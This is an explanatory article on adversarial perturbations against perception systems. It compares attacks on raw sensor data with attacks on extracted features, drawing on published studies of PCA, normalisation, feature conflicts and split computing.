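# Are extracted features harder to attack than raw sensor data? Camera, lidar and inertial perception

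## What is the difference between attacking raw sensor data and attacking extracted features?

A perception system turns a machine's sensor measurements into a description of its surroundings or motion, such as a cyclist eight metres ahead or a wearer climbing stairs. Self-driving cars, drones, robots and fitness watches all have one. In nearly all of them, a feature extractor first converts the raw input into another set of numbers, the features, and a later stage, the head, turns the features into a label, a box around an object or some other output. Engineers write some extractors by hand, such as one that averages acceleration over two seconds or counts the laser points in a grid cell, and train others, such as the early layers of a neural network.

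An adversarial perturbation is a change someone makes to a model's input data to cause an error. It is usually small, but it changes each input value in the direction that pushes the model's output the same way, so the effects add up. The effects of random noise mostly cancel, because some push the output up and others push it down. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a terminology guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classes such changes as evasion attacks, which alter the samples a deployed model receives but not the model itself.

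Extracted features may seem harder to attack than raw data because averaging, rounding and abstraction discard detail, and so seem likely to discard a small perturbation. Judging this idea requires knowing where in the pipeline the attacker acts.

### From physical signal to features

Each pixel on a camera's sensor measures brightness through a filter of one colour. The output is a RAW image, a mosaic with one number per pixel. An image signal processor (ISP), usually a dedicated chip, then fills in the missing colours, reduces noise, sharpens the image and adjusts its tones. This produces an RGB image with three numbers per pixel. A neural network then computes features from the RGB image layer by layer. *SoK*, a survey of attacks on self-driving cars (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), describes an object detector's final output as a set of boxes, each with a class label and a confidence score.

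*Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (Phan, Mannan and Heide, 2021) writes this chain as g(h(x)), where x is the RAW image, h the ISP and g the classifier. An attacker can put a printed pattern into the scene, alter the RAW data, or alter the RGB image that the ISP outputs. These are different attacks because the ISP can destroy a pattern, amplify it or introduce a new one. The word "raw" is ambiguous for cameras, because the ISP has already processed the RGB image that the network takes as raw input.

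A lidar fires laser pulses in many fixed directions and times their reflections. The delay of each reflection gives a distance, which together with the pulse's direction gives a point in space. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2020) describes the resulting point cloud as a list of positions, each with the intensity of the captured return. Standard image networks need a regular grid, and a point cloud is sparse and irregular, so many detectors re-encode it first. Some project the points onto a top-down map, called the bird's-eye view, and fill each cell with hand-designed quantities. Apollo 5.0, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, uses six such maps. Others divide space into small boxes, or voxels, and compute learned features for the points inside each box. Some networks instead process the points directly. An attacker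 can target the sensor physically by sending it laser pulses with the right delay, which makes it register reflections from objects that do not exist. Someone with access to the car's computers could instead edit the point cloud, or the maps and features computed from it.

Inertial sensors measure the motion of the device that carries them. In an accelerometer, a microscopic mass on springs shifts when the device speeds up or slows down. In a gyroscope, rotation deflects a vibrating mass. Electronics convert these movements into a stream of readings. *Adversarial Transferability in Wearable Sensor Systems* (Sah and Ghasemzadeh, 2020) describes the usual stages for recognising human activity: filter the signal, cut it into time windows, compute statistics for each window, and classify the statistics. A convolutional network can replace the last two stages. It takes the raw window as input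 and learns the features and classifier together, so the only features are the network's internal values.

*Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey covering robots and vehicles, describes attacks that play a tone at an inertial sensor's resonant frequency, which moves the mass inside the sensor even though the device is still. It also describes electromagnetic interference with the link between a drone's inertial sensor and its flight controller, which corrupts readings that are already digital. For cameras, it lists an attack that intercepts the image data before the operating system processes it.

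### Budgets, knowledge and gradients

An attacker adds a perturbation δ to the input x of a model f, where y is the correct label for x. The attack succeeds if f(x) = y but f(x + δ) ≠ y, with δ inside some limit. Without the limit the problem is trivial, since an attacker could replace a picture of a stop sign with a picture of a dog.

The size of a perturbation is often measured by its l2 or l∞ norm. The l2 norm is the straight-line distance, found by squaring the changes, adding them up and taking the square root. The l∞ norm is the largest change to any single number. For example, adding 0.01 to every number in a window of 128 readings on three axes (384 numbers) gives a perturbation with an l∞ norm of 0.01 and an l2 norm of 0.01 × √384, or about 0.2. The budget, ε, is the largest perturbation allowed, and it is hard to interpret without knowing the norm and the point in the pipeline where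 it applies. Physical attacks often need a different kind of budget. Sun and colleagues allow at most 200 false points within a horizontal angle of 10 degrees, based on what their laser equipment could do.

Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows the whole model, including its weights. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals and can at most submit inputs and observe outputs. Vassilev and colleagues place gray-box attackers between the two, such as one who knows the feature representation but not everything else. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of originally correct outputs that the attack makes wrong. But an attack meant to create a phantom car succeeds when the detector's confidence in the phantom exceeds its reporting threshold.

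The basic white-box method comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Let L be the loss, a number that rises as the model's output gets worse. Its gradient ∇L has one entry per input number, and that entry tells the attacker how fast the loss changes as the input number increases. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) keeps only the signs and spends the full budget on every number at once:

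δ = ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model to explain why such a crude step can work. If the model sums its inputs multiplied by weights w, the perturbation changes the sum by w · δ. When each element of δ has size ε and the same sign as its weight, every term is positive and the total change is εmn, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of the weights. The l∞ norm of the perturbation stays at ε however large n is. A RAW image of 1920 by 1200 pixels has 2.3 million inputs, so a change too small to notice in any pixel can still add up to a large change in the output. This makes the popular idea that extracted features are harder to attack somewhat plausible, because a few hundred features give far fewer terms to add up. The argument is not conclusive, though, because the weights on those features may be much larger.

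For a model with curved responses, a single step may overshoot or head the wrong way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient each time. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give the update as

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)))

If a step leaves the allowed region around the original x, the projection Π moves the result back to the nearest allowed point. With an l∞ budget, this means clipping each number to within ε of its original value. Attackers often restart PGD from several random points in the region and keep the most damaging result.

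Both methods need a useful gradient, and feature extractors can easily spoil it. The number of lidar points in a voxel stays constant while a point moves inside the voxel and jumps when the point crosses the boundary, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. PGD then fails because it has no gradient to use, and the model looks robust although damaging perturbations exist. This is called gradient masking, which *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) defines as a local gradient that does not usefully line up with the direction of the nearest adversarial examples.

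*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes how to attack a pipeline that contains a stage with no usable gradient. The attacker runs the real pipeline forwards but replaces that stage with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. If the pipeline contains random steps, the attacker averages the gradient over many draws. An attack designed this way against the whole pipeline, including its defences, is an adaptive attack. The paper also lists signs of gradient masking that readers can look for in published results: one-step attacks that beat iterated ones, black-box attacks that beat white-box ones, and a success rate that stays below 100% even when the perturbation can be any size. If the attacker never adapted to the extractor, an experiment in which extraction seems to stop the attack is weak evidence that extraction makes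 the system harder to attack.

### Two places to add the perturbation

Write the model as head(extractor(x)). An input attack perturbs what goes into the extractor:

head(extractor(x + δ)) ≠ y

A feature attack perturbs what comes out:

head(extractor(x) + δ) ≠ y

Zhang, Abdi and colleagues (2023) use this pair of definitions in *Adversarial Attacks to Latent Representations of Distributed Neural Networks in Split Computing*, with a limit on the norm of δ in each. The two δ have different lengths and often different units. Zhang and colleagues point out that pixel values lie between fixed limits, while a network's internal values do not. Using the same ε for both therefore does not by itself make the comparison fair.

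A feature attack can also produce features that no sensor signal could. Suppose the features of an accelerometer window are its average and its maximum. An attacker who edits them directly can set the maximum below the average, which is impossible for any real window of readings. A changed feature vector is realisable if some possible sensor signal would produce it, and this one is not. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) analyse the general problem in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, mostly for malicious software. Extractors usually map many inputs to the same features and leave some feature vectors without any input, so an attacker who has found a damaging feature vector may be unable to build an object that yields it. Changing the input to alter one feature can also alter others. For example, raising the largest reading in a window also raises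 the average. Pierazzi and colleagues call such unplanned changes side-effect features.

This obstacle protects less than it seems to. If the extractor has usable gradients, as a neural network generally does, an attacker can follow them back to the raw input and alter that directly, instead of choosing a feature vector and then searching for a signal to match. The resulting features are then always the output of a real extraction, though the signal must still be physically possible. Adv-LiDAR, a lidar attack that Sun and colleagues restate, considers only feature maps that the preprocessing would compute from spoofed points, and only points that the laser equipment can place.

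The literature does not use these terms consistently. In *Towards Feature Space Adversarial Attack* (2020), a "feature space attack" changes an image's features inside an encoder and then decodes them into a natural-looking image. The target model receives that image as normal input, so this is an input attack with an unusual limit on how much the attacker may change.

### Suppression, head sensitivity and access

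"Features are harder to attack" can mean that the extractor shrinks a perturbation of the raw input (suppression). It can also mean that a perturbation of a given size does less harm when added to the features than when added to the input. This depends on head sensitivity, which is how much a change of a given size in the features alters the output. Finally, it can mean that attackers have more trouble reaching the features than reaching the sensor.

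Whether an input attack works depends on both suppression, meaning how much the extractor shrinks the perturbation, and how sensitive the head is to the change that remains. Imagine a motion detector that averages 100 accelerometer readings and reports movement when the average exceeds 1.05 g. The true average is 1.00 g, and an attacker adds 0.1 g to every reading. This perturbation has an l2 norm of 1 g but moves the average by only 0.1 g, which is the most that any perturbation with that norm could move it. The extractor has shrunk the perturbation tenfold, but the detector still reports movement because a shift of just over 0.05 g is enough to change the head's output. In the l∞ norm, the perturbation doesn't shrink at all, since it measures 0.1 g both before and after extraction.

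Suppose the extractor computes the sum of the readings instead of the average, and the detector's threshold rises to 105. Every input gives the same output as before, so the same input attacks succeed. But the perturbation with an l2 norm of 1 now moves the feature by 10, so the extractor amplifies it instead of suppressing it. The head is also far less sensitive. Adding 0.1 directly to the feature flipped the averaging detector but has no effect on the summing one. The change of units makes the features look much harder to attack, but the device is no safer.

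An attacker's access to the features depends on where the hardware stores or sends them. If the detector's chip holds the average in its own memory, an attacker outside the device has to manipulate the accelerometer, perhaps with sound. If a watch sends the average to a phone over an insecure radio link, the attacker can change it in transit without touching the sensor. Zhang and colleagues study a larger version of this arrangement, called split computing, in which a mobile device runs the first layers of a network and sends the features to a server that runs the rest. A white-box attacker may know every weight in a car's network and still be unable to write to its memory.

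Attackers also have limited access to raw data. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey that traces sensor errors through whole vehicles, note that lidar spoofing can place only a limited number of points within a narrow angle, and that newer sensors include countermeasures. An injected error changes the vehicle's behaviour only if it persists through sensor fusion and later modules. A digital input attack that edits every pixel or point at will can therefore assume more access than a roadside attacker has.

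## Can feature extraction cancel an adversarial perturbation in principle?

A feature extractor can remove some perturbations completely. For example, if an attacker adds 0.1 g to every odd-numbered accelerometer reading and subtracts 0.1 g from every even-numbered one, the motion detector's average of 100 readings does not change, so neither does its output. Any linear extractor that produces fewer numbers than it receives ignores some perturbations in this way. Such an extractor can be written as f(x) = Wx, where W is a matrix of weights, and it ignores every perturbation δ for which Wδ = 0. If it turns a window of 384 readings into 10 features, at least 374 linearly independent perturbations have no effect on the features.

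Principal component analysis (PCA) is a standard extractor of this type. It finds the directions in which the training data vary most, keeps the first few and discards the rest, so an attacker can no longer exploit the discarded ones. *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations* (Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues, 2017) used PCA to defend classifiers of images and of human activity. White-box attackers who knew about the defence needed about twice the resources to succeed.

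That gain is much smaller than full cancellation, because an attacker who knows the extractor can avoid the directions it maps to zero. Following the gradient does this automatically. The gradient of the loss with respect to the raw input is Wᵀ times the gradient with respect to the features, and a vector of that form has no component in any direction that W maps to zero.

Random noise is not chosen to shift the average, so testing with it makes averaging look more protective than it is. Suppose each of the 100 readings carries independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 g. The positive and negative errors mostly cancel, and the standard deviation of the average is 0.1/√100, or 0.01 g, a tenfold reduction. The constant offset of 0.1 g that fooled the detector earlier is about as large as this noise in the l2 norm, but it shifts the average by the full 0.1 g.

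### Shrinking the perturbation and the classes together

The Lipschitz constant of an extractor limits how much any perturbation can move its features. It is the smallest number L for which

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ L‖δ‖

holds for every input x and every perturbation δ. If L is 0.1, a perturbation of size 1 at the input moves the features by at most 0.1. The head has a Lipschitz constant too, and the product of the two limits how far the attacker can move the final output.

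A small L does not by itself make a system safer. Multiplying every reading by 0.1 changes only the units, like the choice between a sum and an average in the motion detector. It shrinks the distance between classes by the same factor as the perturbation. Suppression therefore helps only if the extractor shrinks perturbations more than it shrinks the distance between classes, with both measured in the same space.

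For a linear extractor and a linear head with two classes, Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025), in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, express this comparison as a formula. Let u be the head's weights and m(x) the margin, which is how far the head's score lies on the correct side of its threshold. No perturbation with an l2 norm below

m(x) / ‖Wᵀu‖₂

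can change the output. If the threshold is zero, multiplying W by 0.1 divides both the margin and ‖Wᵀu‖₂ by ten, and the protected radius stays the same. For an l∞ budget, the denominator becomes the sum of the absolute values of Wᵀu.

This second version gives a reason to prefer extractors in which each feature depends on few inputs. If a feature's weights have an l2 norm of 1 and are spread evenly over 100 inputs, each weight is 0.1 and their sum is 10, so an attacker who may change every input by ε can move the feature by 10ε. If the weights are spread evenly over only four inputs, each is 0.5 and the attacker can move the feature by only 2ε. With an l2 budget of ε, the attacker can move either feature by at most ε.

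Sparse PCA produces features of the second kind. Steunou and colleagues claim that sparsity helps in both norms, but their l2 argument is weak. Ordinary PCA already has a Lipschitz constant of 1 in that norm, and sparse PCA cannot have a smaller one, because they require each row of its matrix to have length 1. In their experiments, they put a small neural network on top of each extractor and tested it on the MNIST handwritten digits and on a two-class task drawn from the CIFAR-10 photographs. Accuracy under strong attacks fell more slowly with sparse PCA than with ordinary PCA. Since both systems used extraction, this comparison does not establish that either is harder to attack than a classifier of raw pixels. *A Robust Optimization Approach to Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (2026) also links sparsity to robustness, by optimising PCA against worst-case perturbations and obtaining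 sparse components.

### Normalisation can amplify a perturbation

Many pipelines standardise their features by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. If a feature has a standard deviation of 0.01, this turns a change of 0.01 into a change of 1. Neural networks often contain a learned version called batch normalisation, which replaces an internal value h with

γ · (h − μ) / √(σ² + c) + β

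During training, μ and σ² are the mean and variance of h over a batch of examples. The small constant c prevents division by zero, and the network learns γ and β. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) treats all of these as constants once training ends, so the layer only multiplies each value by a fixed number and adds another. *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* (2018) leaves out c and gives the layer's Lipschitz constant as the largest value of |γ/σ| among its features. A single feature that hardly varies has a small σ, which can make the Lipschitz constant very large.

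Amplification alone does no harm, because it also moves the classes apart. Normalisation can do harm because it changes the relative size of features. Suppose one feature typically varies by 1 and another by 0.01, and both help to predict the class. Without normalisation, the head needs a weight 100 times as large on the second feature to use both equally. With normalisation, it can do so with equal weights. If the head uses both equally, an attacker can match the effect of the second feature's normal variation by changing that feature by only 0.01.

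In two studies, batch normalisation raised image classifiers' accuracy on clean images and lowered it under attack. *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* (Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues, 2019) compared classifiers trained with and without batch normalisation, using projected gradient descent (PGD) for the attacks. *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability* (Benz, Zhang and Kweon, 2020) made similar comparisons.

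| Network and images | Researchers | Clean accuracy without / with batch normalisation | Accuracy under attack without / with batch normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG8, SVHN | Galloway and colleagues | 92.6% / 94.5% | 27.1% / 10% (l∞) |
| VGG8, CIFAR-10 | Galloway and colleagues | 87.9% / 88.7% | 52.9% / 35.7% (l∞) |
| ResNet50, CIFAR-10 | Benz and colleagues | 92.2% / 95.6% | 29.2% / 9.2% (l2) |
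| ResNet50, ImageNet | Benz and colleagues | 71.6% / 76.5% | 28.0% / 19.5% (l2) |

Accuracy under random noise was again a misleading guide to accuracy under attack. Galloway and colleagues tested four more pairs of ready-made ImageNet networks, and batch normalisation improved accuracy under random noise in three pairs but lowered it under PGD in all four, by 8.5 to 11 percentage points. They also tested the theory that models become more vulnerable as the number of inputs grows. The relationship disappeared when they replaced batch normalisation with weight decay, which penalises large weights during training. This weakens the idea that an extractor protects the head merely by giving it fewer inputs.

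Benz and colleagues found that layer, instance and group normalisation, which compute the mean and variance from a single example, each also reduced accuracy under attack in all seven combinations of network and dataset they tested. They attribute this to normalised networks relying more on non-robust features, patterns that predict the label in ordinary images but that a small perturbation can reverse. This explanation fits the example of the feature that varies by 0.01, although the experiments do not isolate that mechanism.

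Two theoretical results appear to conflict on whether normalisation layers lower a network's Lipschitz constant. *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (Than, 2025) proves that they can reduce it exponentially as their number grows. The proof assumes that the values entering the layers have a large variance, so that dividing by the standard deviation shrinks them. *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues, 2026) proves that the constant can also grow exponentially with depth, even when none of the weight matrices stretches its input. The proof constructs two nearly identical inputs, one with an exact redundancy that the other slightly breaks. Normalisation magnifies this difference at successive layers until the outputs are far apart.

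The theorems are compatible because they apply under different conditions. Soleymani and colleagues prove a worst-case result, and in their simulations the difference between randomly chosen neighbouring inputs hardly grew with depth. Their proof also assumes that the network recomputes its normalising statistics from the input, as batch normalisation does in training, whereas a deployed network usually keeps them fixed. They found a related effect in a trained 56-layer network on CIFAR-10, but with random noise instead of an optimised attack. Noise that introduced new patterns into an image lowered accuracy much more than equally strong noise that changed only the strength of existing patterns.

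Designers cannot simply leave out the batch normalisation layers. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) found that networks without them were more robust but less accurate and harder to train. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) describes networks that diverged or failed to train when the layers were kept but their amplifying effect was removed. It instead set an adjustable upper limit on the amplification.

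### When two inputs collide

Whether an extractor suppresses or amplifies an adversarial perturbation depends on its weights and on the data. *A Theoretical Perspective on the Robustness of Feature Extractors* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Zhao, 2023) gives a more general argument that covers every possible head on a given extractor.

Suppose two inputs, u and v, have different correct labels, and an attacker can move u to ũ and v to ṽ, each within the budget, so that f(ũ) = f(ṽ). The head then receives the same features in both cases and must give the same output, which is wrong for at least one of them. Bhagoji and colleagues call this a conflict. More training or a larger head cannot resolve it, because the features contain no information that distinguishes the two inputs.

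A graph that links every conflicting pair in a dataset can be used to compute the lowest average loss that any head could achieve under attack. *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (2021) first introduced this method for classifiers of raw inputs, where two inputs conflict only if perturbations can make them identical.

The smallest budget that creates a conflict between u and v is their induced distance:

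ε\*(u, v) = min max(‖u − ũ‖, ‖v − ṽ‖), over all ũ and ṽ with f(ũ) = f(ṽ)

Without an extractor, the cheapest meeting point is halfway between the inputs, so the induced distance is ½‖v − u‖. For a linear extractor and an l2 budget, it has an equally simple form. Any matrix W can be written as UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are the perpendicular directions that the extractor keeps, each of length 1. Σ contains the factors by which it stretches or shrinks them, and U rotates the result. The cheapest attack moves the two inputs by equal and opposite amounts, δ and −δ, so it needs

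Wδ = ½W(v − u)

U and Σ act in the same way on both sides and cancel, leaving Vᵀδ = ½Vᵀ(v − u). The shortest δ that satisfies this has length

½‖Vᵀ(v − u)‖

Only the part of the difference between u and v that lies in the kept directions affects the induced distance. Σ has cancelled, so how strongly the extractor shrinks or amplifies those directions doesn't matter, because the best head can compensate. Standardising the features with fixed statistics therefore leaves the induced distance unchanged. Any harm from batch normalisation in a deployed network comes from its effect on what the network learns.

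For example, let u = (0, 0) and v = (6, 8). The distance between them is 10, so to make the raw inputs coincide, an attacker has to move each by 5, to (3, 4). Now let the extractor keep only the first coordinate. The attacker can give both points the feature 3 by moving each by only 3, u to (3, 0) and v to (3, 8). If the attacker can move each point by at most 4, some classifier of the raw inputs can label both points correctly under attack, but no classifier of the feature can.

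An extractor can never increase the induced distance. If two perturbed inputs are identical, their features are identical too, so every conflict at the input remains after extraction. An extractor and head also form a classifier of raw inputs, so the best classifier that uses the extractor cannot outperform the best classifier of raw inputs. Extraction, linear or not, therefore cannot raise the robustness of the best possible classifier. This conclusion concerns input attacks, and an information-theoretic argument about perturbations added directly to a network's internal values needs separate treatment.

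Actual classifiers fall short of the best possible one, and extraction can help them. Bao, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks through Embedded Feature Selection*, illustrate this with two classes of data. The first feature averages 2 in one class and 4 in the other, while the second averages 3 in both and carries no information about the class. They trained a linear classifier on ten examples of each class. Chance patterns in such a small sample led the classifier to use the second feature, which tilted the boundary between the classes. Removing that feature moved the boundary much closer to the ideal one.

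The ideal boundary is where the first feature equals 3, a distance of 1 from the point (2, 3). If the learned classifier gives the second feature half the weight of the first, the boundary tilts, and if it still passes through (3, 3), the distance falls to about 0.89. Removing the useless second feature restores the distance to 1, but extraction can't increase it further here.

### Which layers cause conflicts?

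Networks discard information through their activation functions as well as through narrow layers. The most common activation function, ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero. Bhagoji and colleagues apply a ReLU to each coordinate of u = (1, 4) and v = (9, −5). An attacker needs a budget of about 6.02 to make the raw points coincide. A budget of 5 is enough to make the ReLU outputs coincide, because the attacker can move u to (4, 0) and v to (4, −5), and the ReLUs turn both into (4, 0).

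An extractor can also discard the overall size of a signal. In another of their examples, the only feature is a point's angle from the origin. A perturbation of length 0.1 changes the angle of (1, 0) by less than six degrees, but it can change the angle of (0.05, 0) to any value. Both points start with the same angle, so features alone are not enough to determine how easily an attacker at the sensor can change them.

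Bhagoji and colleagues measured such losses in trained networks, using two-class problems from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which contains pictures of clothing in the same format. Their main network had fully connected layers of 300 and 200 units and an output layer. For pairs of images with different labels, they searched for the smallest l2 budget that produced a conflict after each stage.

The first linear layer, which reduces 784 pixels to 300 numbers, raised the lowest loss that any later classifier could achieve under attack. The ReLUs that followed raised it considerably further. The second linear layer added little, but the second set of ReLUs had a measurable effect, especially in the network with ordinary training. Versions of the network with layers half or a quarter as wide were less robust. In a convolutional network, the first linear layer produces more numbers than it receives,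 and it did not raise this minimum loss.

Networks trained on adversarial examples generally had more robust features than networks trained on clean images. But training with larger perturbations did not always help, and sometimes made features less robust to smaller ones.

For the nonlinear layers, the search can miss the conflict that needs the smallest perturbation, but any conflict it finds is real, so these extractors may be worse than the measurements suggest but not better. A form of PGD was far less effective at finding conflicts than the researchers' own algorithm. The networks and images were small, and the method does not cover networks with attention, which many recent vision models use.

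### Features with a proven limit

Feature extraction cannot create robustness that the data do not allow, but it can make the robustness they do allow easier to use. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (Garg, Sharan and colleagues, 2018) constructs features with a proven limit on how far an attacker can move them. The features must also vary across the dataset, because a constant feature would meet such a limit trivially.

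Their method builds a graph with one node for each data point and joins any two points closer than a threshold T. It then assigns each node a number, so that the numbers average zero and their squares add up to one. Among all such assignments, it chooses the one with the smallest sum of squared differences between joined nodes, which gives neighbouring points similar numbers. This assignment is the second eigenvector of the graph's Laplacian matrix, and the smallest sum is the corresponding eigenvalue, λ₂.

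Suppose the data form two clusters of equal size. Points in the same cluster are at most 4ε apart, points in different clusters are at least 10ε apart, and T is 6ε. The graph then has two separate parts, and the feature has one value throughout the first cluster and the opposite value throughout the second. An attacker who moves every point by up to ε changes each distance by at most 2ε. Distances within a cluster are then at most 6ε and distances between clusters are at least 8ε, so the graph still separates the clusters and the feature does not change.

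For less tidy data, Garg and colleagues prove that the whole list of feature values moves by at most

2√2 · √((λ₂⁺ − λ₂⁻) / (λ₃⁻ − λ₂⁻))

apart from a possible reversal of every sign, which does not matter to most classifiers. The plus and minus signs refer to graphs with thresholds of T + 2ε and T − 2ε, and λ₃ is the next eigenvalue. The limit is tight when a small change in the threshold hardly affects λ₂ and when no other assignment of numbers is nearly as good as the chosen one.

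This is consistent with the collision argument, because the clusters in the example are 10ε apart and an attacker would need a budget of at least 5ε to make two raw inputs from different clusters coincide. A robust classifier of the raw input already existed, and the feature makes it easy to find. Garg and colleagues illustrate the practical benefit with data on two concentric high-dimensional spheres. Robust training of standard neural networks is very difficult on such data, but a linear classifier on the spectral features is provably almost perfect, even under attack.

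Garg and colleagues' evidence from real images is weaker. They computed 20 spectral features for MNIST digits and trained a linear classifier on them. At large perturbations, one version was more accurate than a neural network trained to resist PGD. But calculating the gradient through the feature extraction took too much computation, so they made their adversarial images against the neural network and reused them on the spectral classifier. Only the network was therefore tested against an attack designed for it. They warn that stronger attacks might reduce the performance of their features. The method also has to compute the distances between all pairs of images, which takes a lot of computation for large datasets.

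### Does using fewer features help in practice?

Experiments on ordinary dimensionality reduction have produced mixed results, as one would expect if extraction helps some imperfect classifiers and removes useful information from others. Bhagoji and colleagues found in 2017 that it improved robustness, but *The Dilemma Between Data Transformations and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) found the opposite when it tested PCA on time-series data. With 18 features, clean accuracy was still 98.8%, but robustness at an l∞ budget of 0.80 was 43.9% lower than without PCA. With six features, clean accuracy was 95.0% and robustness was 61.0% lower.

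Part of the disagreement concerns how to measure an attack. Bao and colleagues trained linear classifiers to distinguish handwritten sevens from nines, with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights. The penalty pushes many weights to zero, so the classifier uses only some of the pixels. They then looked for the smallest perturbation that changed each classifier's output. With 10 pixels instead of 784, the total change needed across all pixels fell to about a third, but the largest change to any single pixel had to be about ten times as large. Accuracy on unperturbed images fell by about 4.5%.

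Earlier studies measured the total change and concluded that feature selection makes systems less secure. Bao and colleagues object that the same total is a much greater distortion when it falls on 10 pixels than on 784. They therefore divide each distance by the largest distance possible with that number of features, and by this measure the smaller models are more robust in every norm. Their correction is reasonable if the attacker must avoid detection by software that examines only the selected features. It makes less sense if the attacker is limited to a fixed total change, since discarding pixels does not lower that limit.

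The tenfold gain in the l∞ norm does not depend on the correction, but using fewer features may not have caused it. The penalty reduces the sum of the absolute weights, which determines how far an l∞ perturbation can move a linear classifier's score. The penalty might therefore have made the classifier more robust even if the classifier had kept every pixel.

Meymani and Razavi-Far (2026), in *On the Impact of Feature Reduction Techniques on Adversarial Attacks*, compared four reduction methods across five types of classifier. Their dataset contained more than 11,000 malware samples, each described by over 260 features. They tested two attacks on the training data and one on the deployed model. The attack on the deployed model adds the same number to every feature of every test sample. They tried 1,000 numbers within the allowed perturbation size and used the one that did the most damage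 on average across the classifiers.

No method helped in every case, but two gave the most consistent improvements. One ranks features by how much accuracy drops when their values are shuffled, and the other by how much information each gives about the label. PCA slightly reduced the accuracy lost to the attack on the deployed model for a support vector machine, which separates classes with the widest possible margin. For a nearest-neighbour classifier, which classifies an input by the labels of the most similar training examples, PCA made the loss much larger.

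These results give little evidence about what a determined attacker could do at a sensor. Adding one number to all features is a far weaker attack than PGD, which chooses a separate change for every input. A method that removes a uniform shift may do nothing against a perturbation designed to defeat it. Neighbouring malware features also have no physical relationship, whereas adjacent pixels or successive accelerations usually do.

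## Does a perturbation of the same size do less harm to features than to inputs?

An attacker who can alter the features directly bypasses the extractor, so the damage depends only on how sensitive the head is. The strongest evidence that heads tolerate such changes well comes from the split-computing study by Zhang, Abdi, Ashdown and Restuccia, in which a phone and a server share the work of an image classifier. The attacker changes either the image or the features on their way to the server.

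Sending features takes bandwidth, so many split networks include a bottleneck, a narrow layer at the split that reduces the number of features. Zhang and colleagues prove that compressing the features makes them more robust but can reduce accuracy, and that splitting the network at a deeper layer makes them more robust but requires more computation on the phone. An earlier abstract of their paper called features "always more robust" than inputs, assuming the same level of information distortion. The later abstract instead describes the two trade-offs, which is a safer summary because the proof relies heavily on the assumption about distortion.

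### The proof and its assumption

The proof uses mutual information, I(A;B), which is the number of bits by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Let Y be the correct label, X the image and T the features. These form a Markov chain, Y → X → T, which means the features depend on the label only through the image.

The first step defines residual information, I(X;Y|T). This is what the image could still reveal about the label to someone who already has the features. By the chain rule for mutual information, it equals I(X,T;Y) − I(Y;T). The phone computes the features from the image, so having both reveals no more about the label than having the image alone. Therefore

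I(X;Y|T) = I(X;Y) − I(Y;T)

Now let X′ be an image that an attacker has perturbed and T′ the features computed from it. Let T″ be the features of a clean image after an attacker has altered them in transit. Zhang and colleagues use residual information to measure how much an attack distorts the data, and they assume that both attacks distort it equally:

I(X′;Y) − I(Y;T′) = I(X;Y) − I(Y;T″)

The last step is the data processing inequality, a standard theorem by which processing data cannot add information about where the data came from. The attacker makes X′ out of X, so I(X′;Y) can be at most I(X;Y). For the two sides of the equation to stay equal, it follows that

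I(Y;T′) ≤ I(Y;T″)

The features that reach the server therefore hold at least as much information about the label after a feature attack as after an input attack. The same argument holds if an earlier layer's features replace the image, so an attack on a deeper layer leaves at least as much information about the label as an attack on an earlier one.

The assumption of equal distortion ignores the information that an input attack destroys in the image itself. Suppose there are two equally common classes, so the label contains 1 bit, and a clean image reveals all of it. An input attack reduces this to 0.8 bits in the perturbed image and 0.5 bits in its features, so the residual information is 0.3 bits. A feature attack with the same residual information leaves 0.7 bits in the features, because it starts from the full bit. The theorem holds, since 0.5 is less than 0.7. But the input attack has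 destroyed 0.5 bits in total and the feature attack only 0.3, and the difference is the 0.2 bits that the input attack destroyed in the image. If both attacks destroyed the same total, they would leave the same amount of information in the features.

The inequality also does not determine whether the server gets the label right. If an attack on a two-class system reverses every answer, the output still contains a full bit about the label, because anyone who knew of the reversal could undo it. But the server's layers are fixed, so it cannot undo the reversal and its accuracy is zero.

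The Markov chain can also fail because FGSM and PGD use the correct label to choose the perturbation, so the perturbed image can depend on the label in a way that does not pass through the original image. Suppose a smudged digit could be a 1 or a 7. An attacker who knows the answer and darkens the 1s but lightens the 7s has added information about the label, so the data processing inequality no longer applies. The theorem therefore does not hold in general for such attacks. This matters little for the experiments, because Zhang and colleagues used only images that the network had already classified correctly. For those images, the correct label is the same as the network's own prediction, which depends only on the image, so the attacker adds no outside information.

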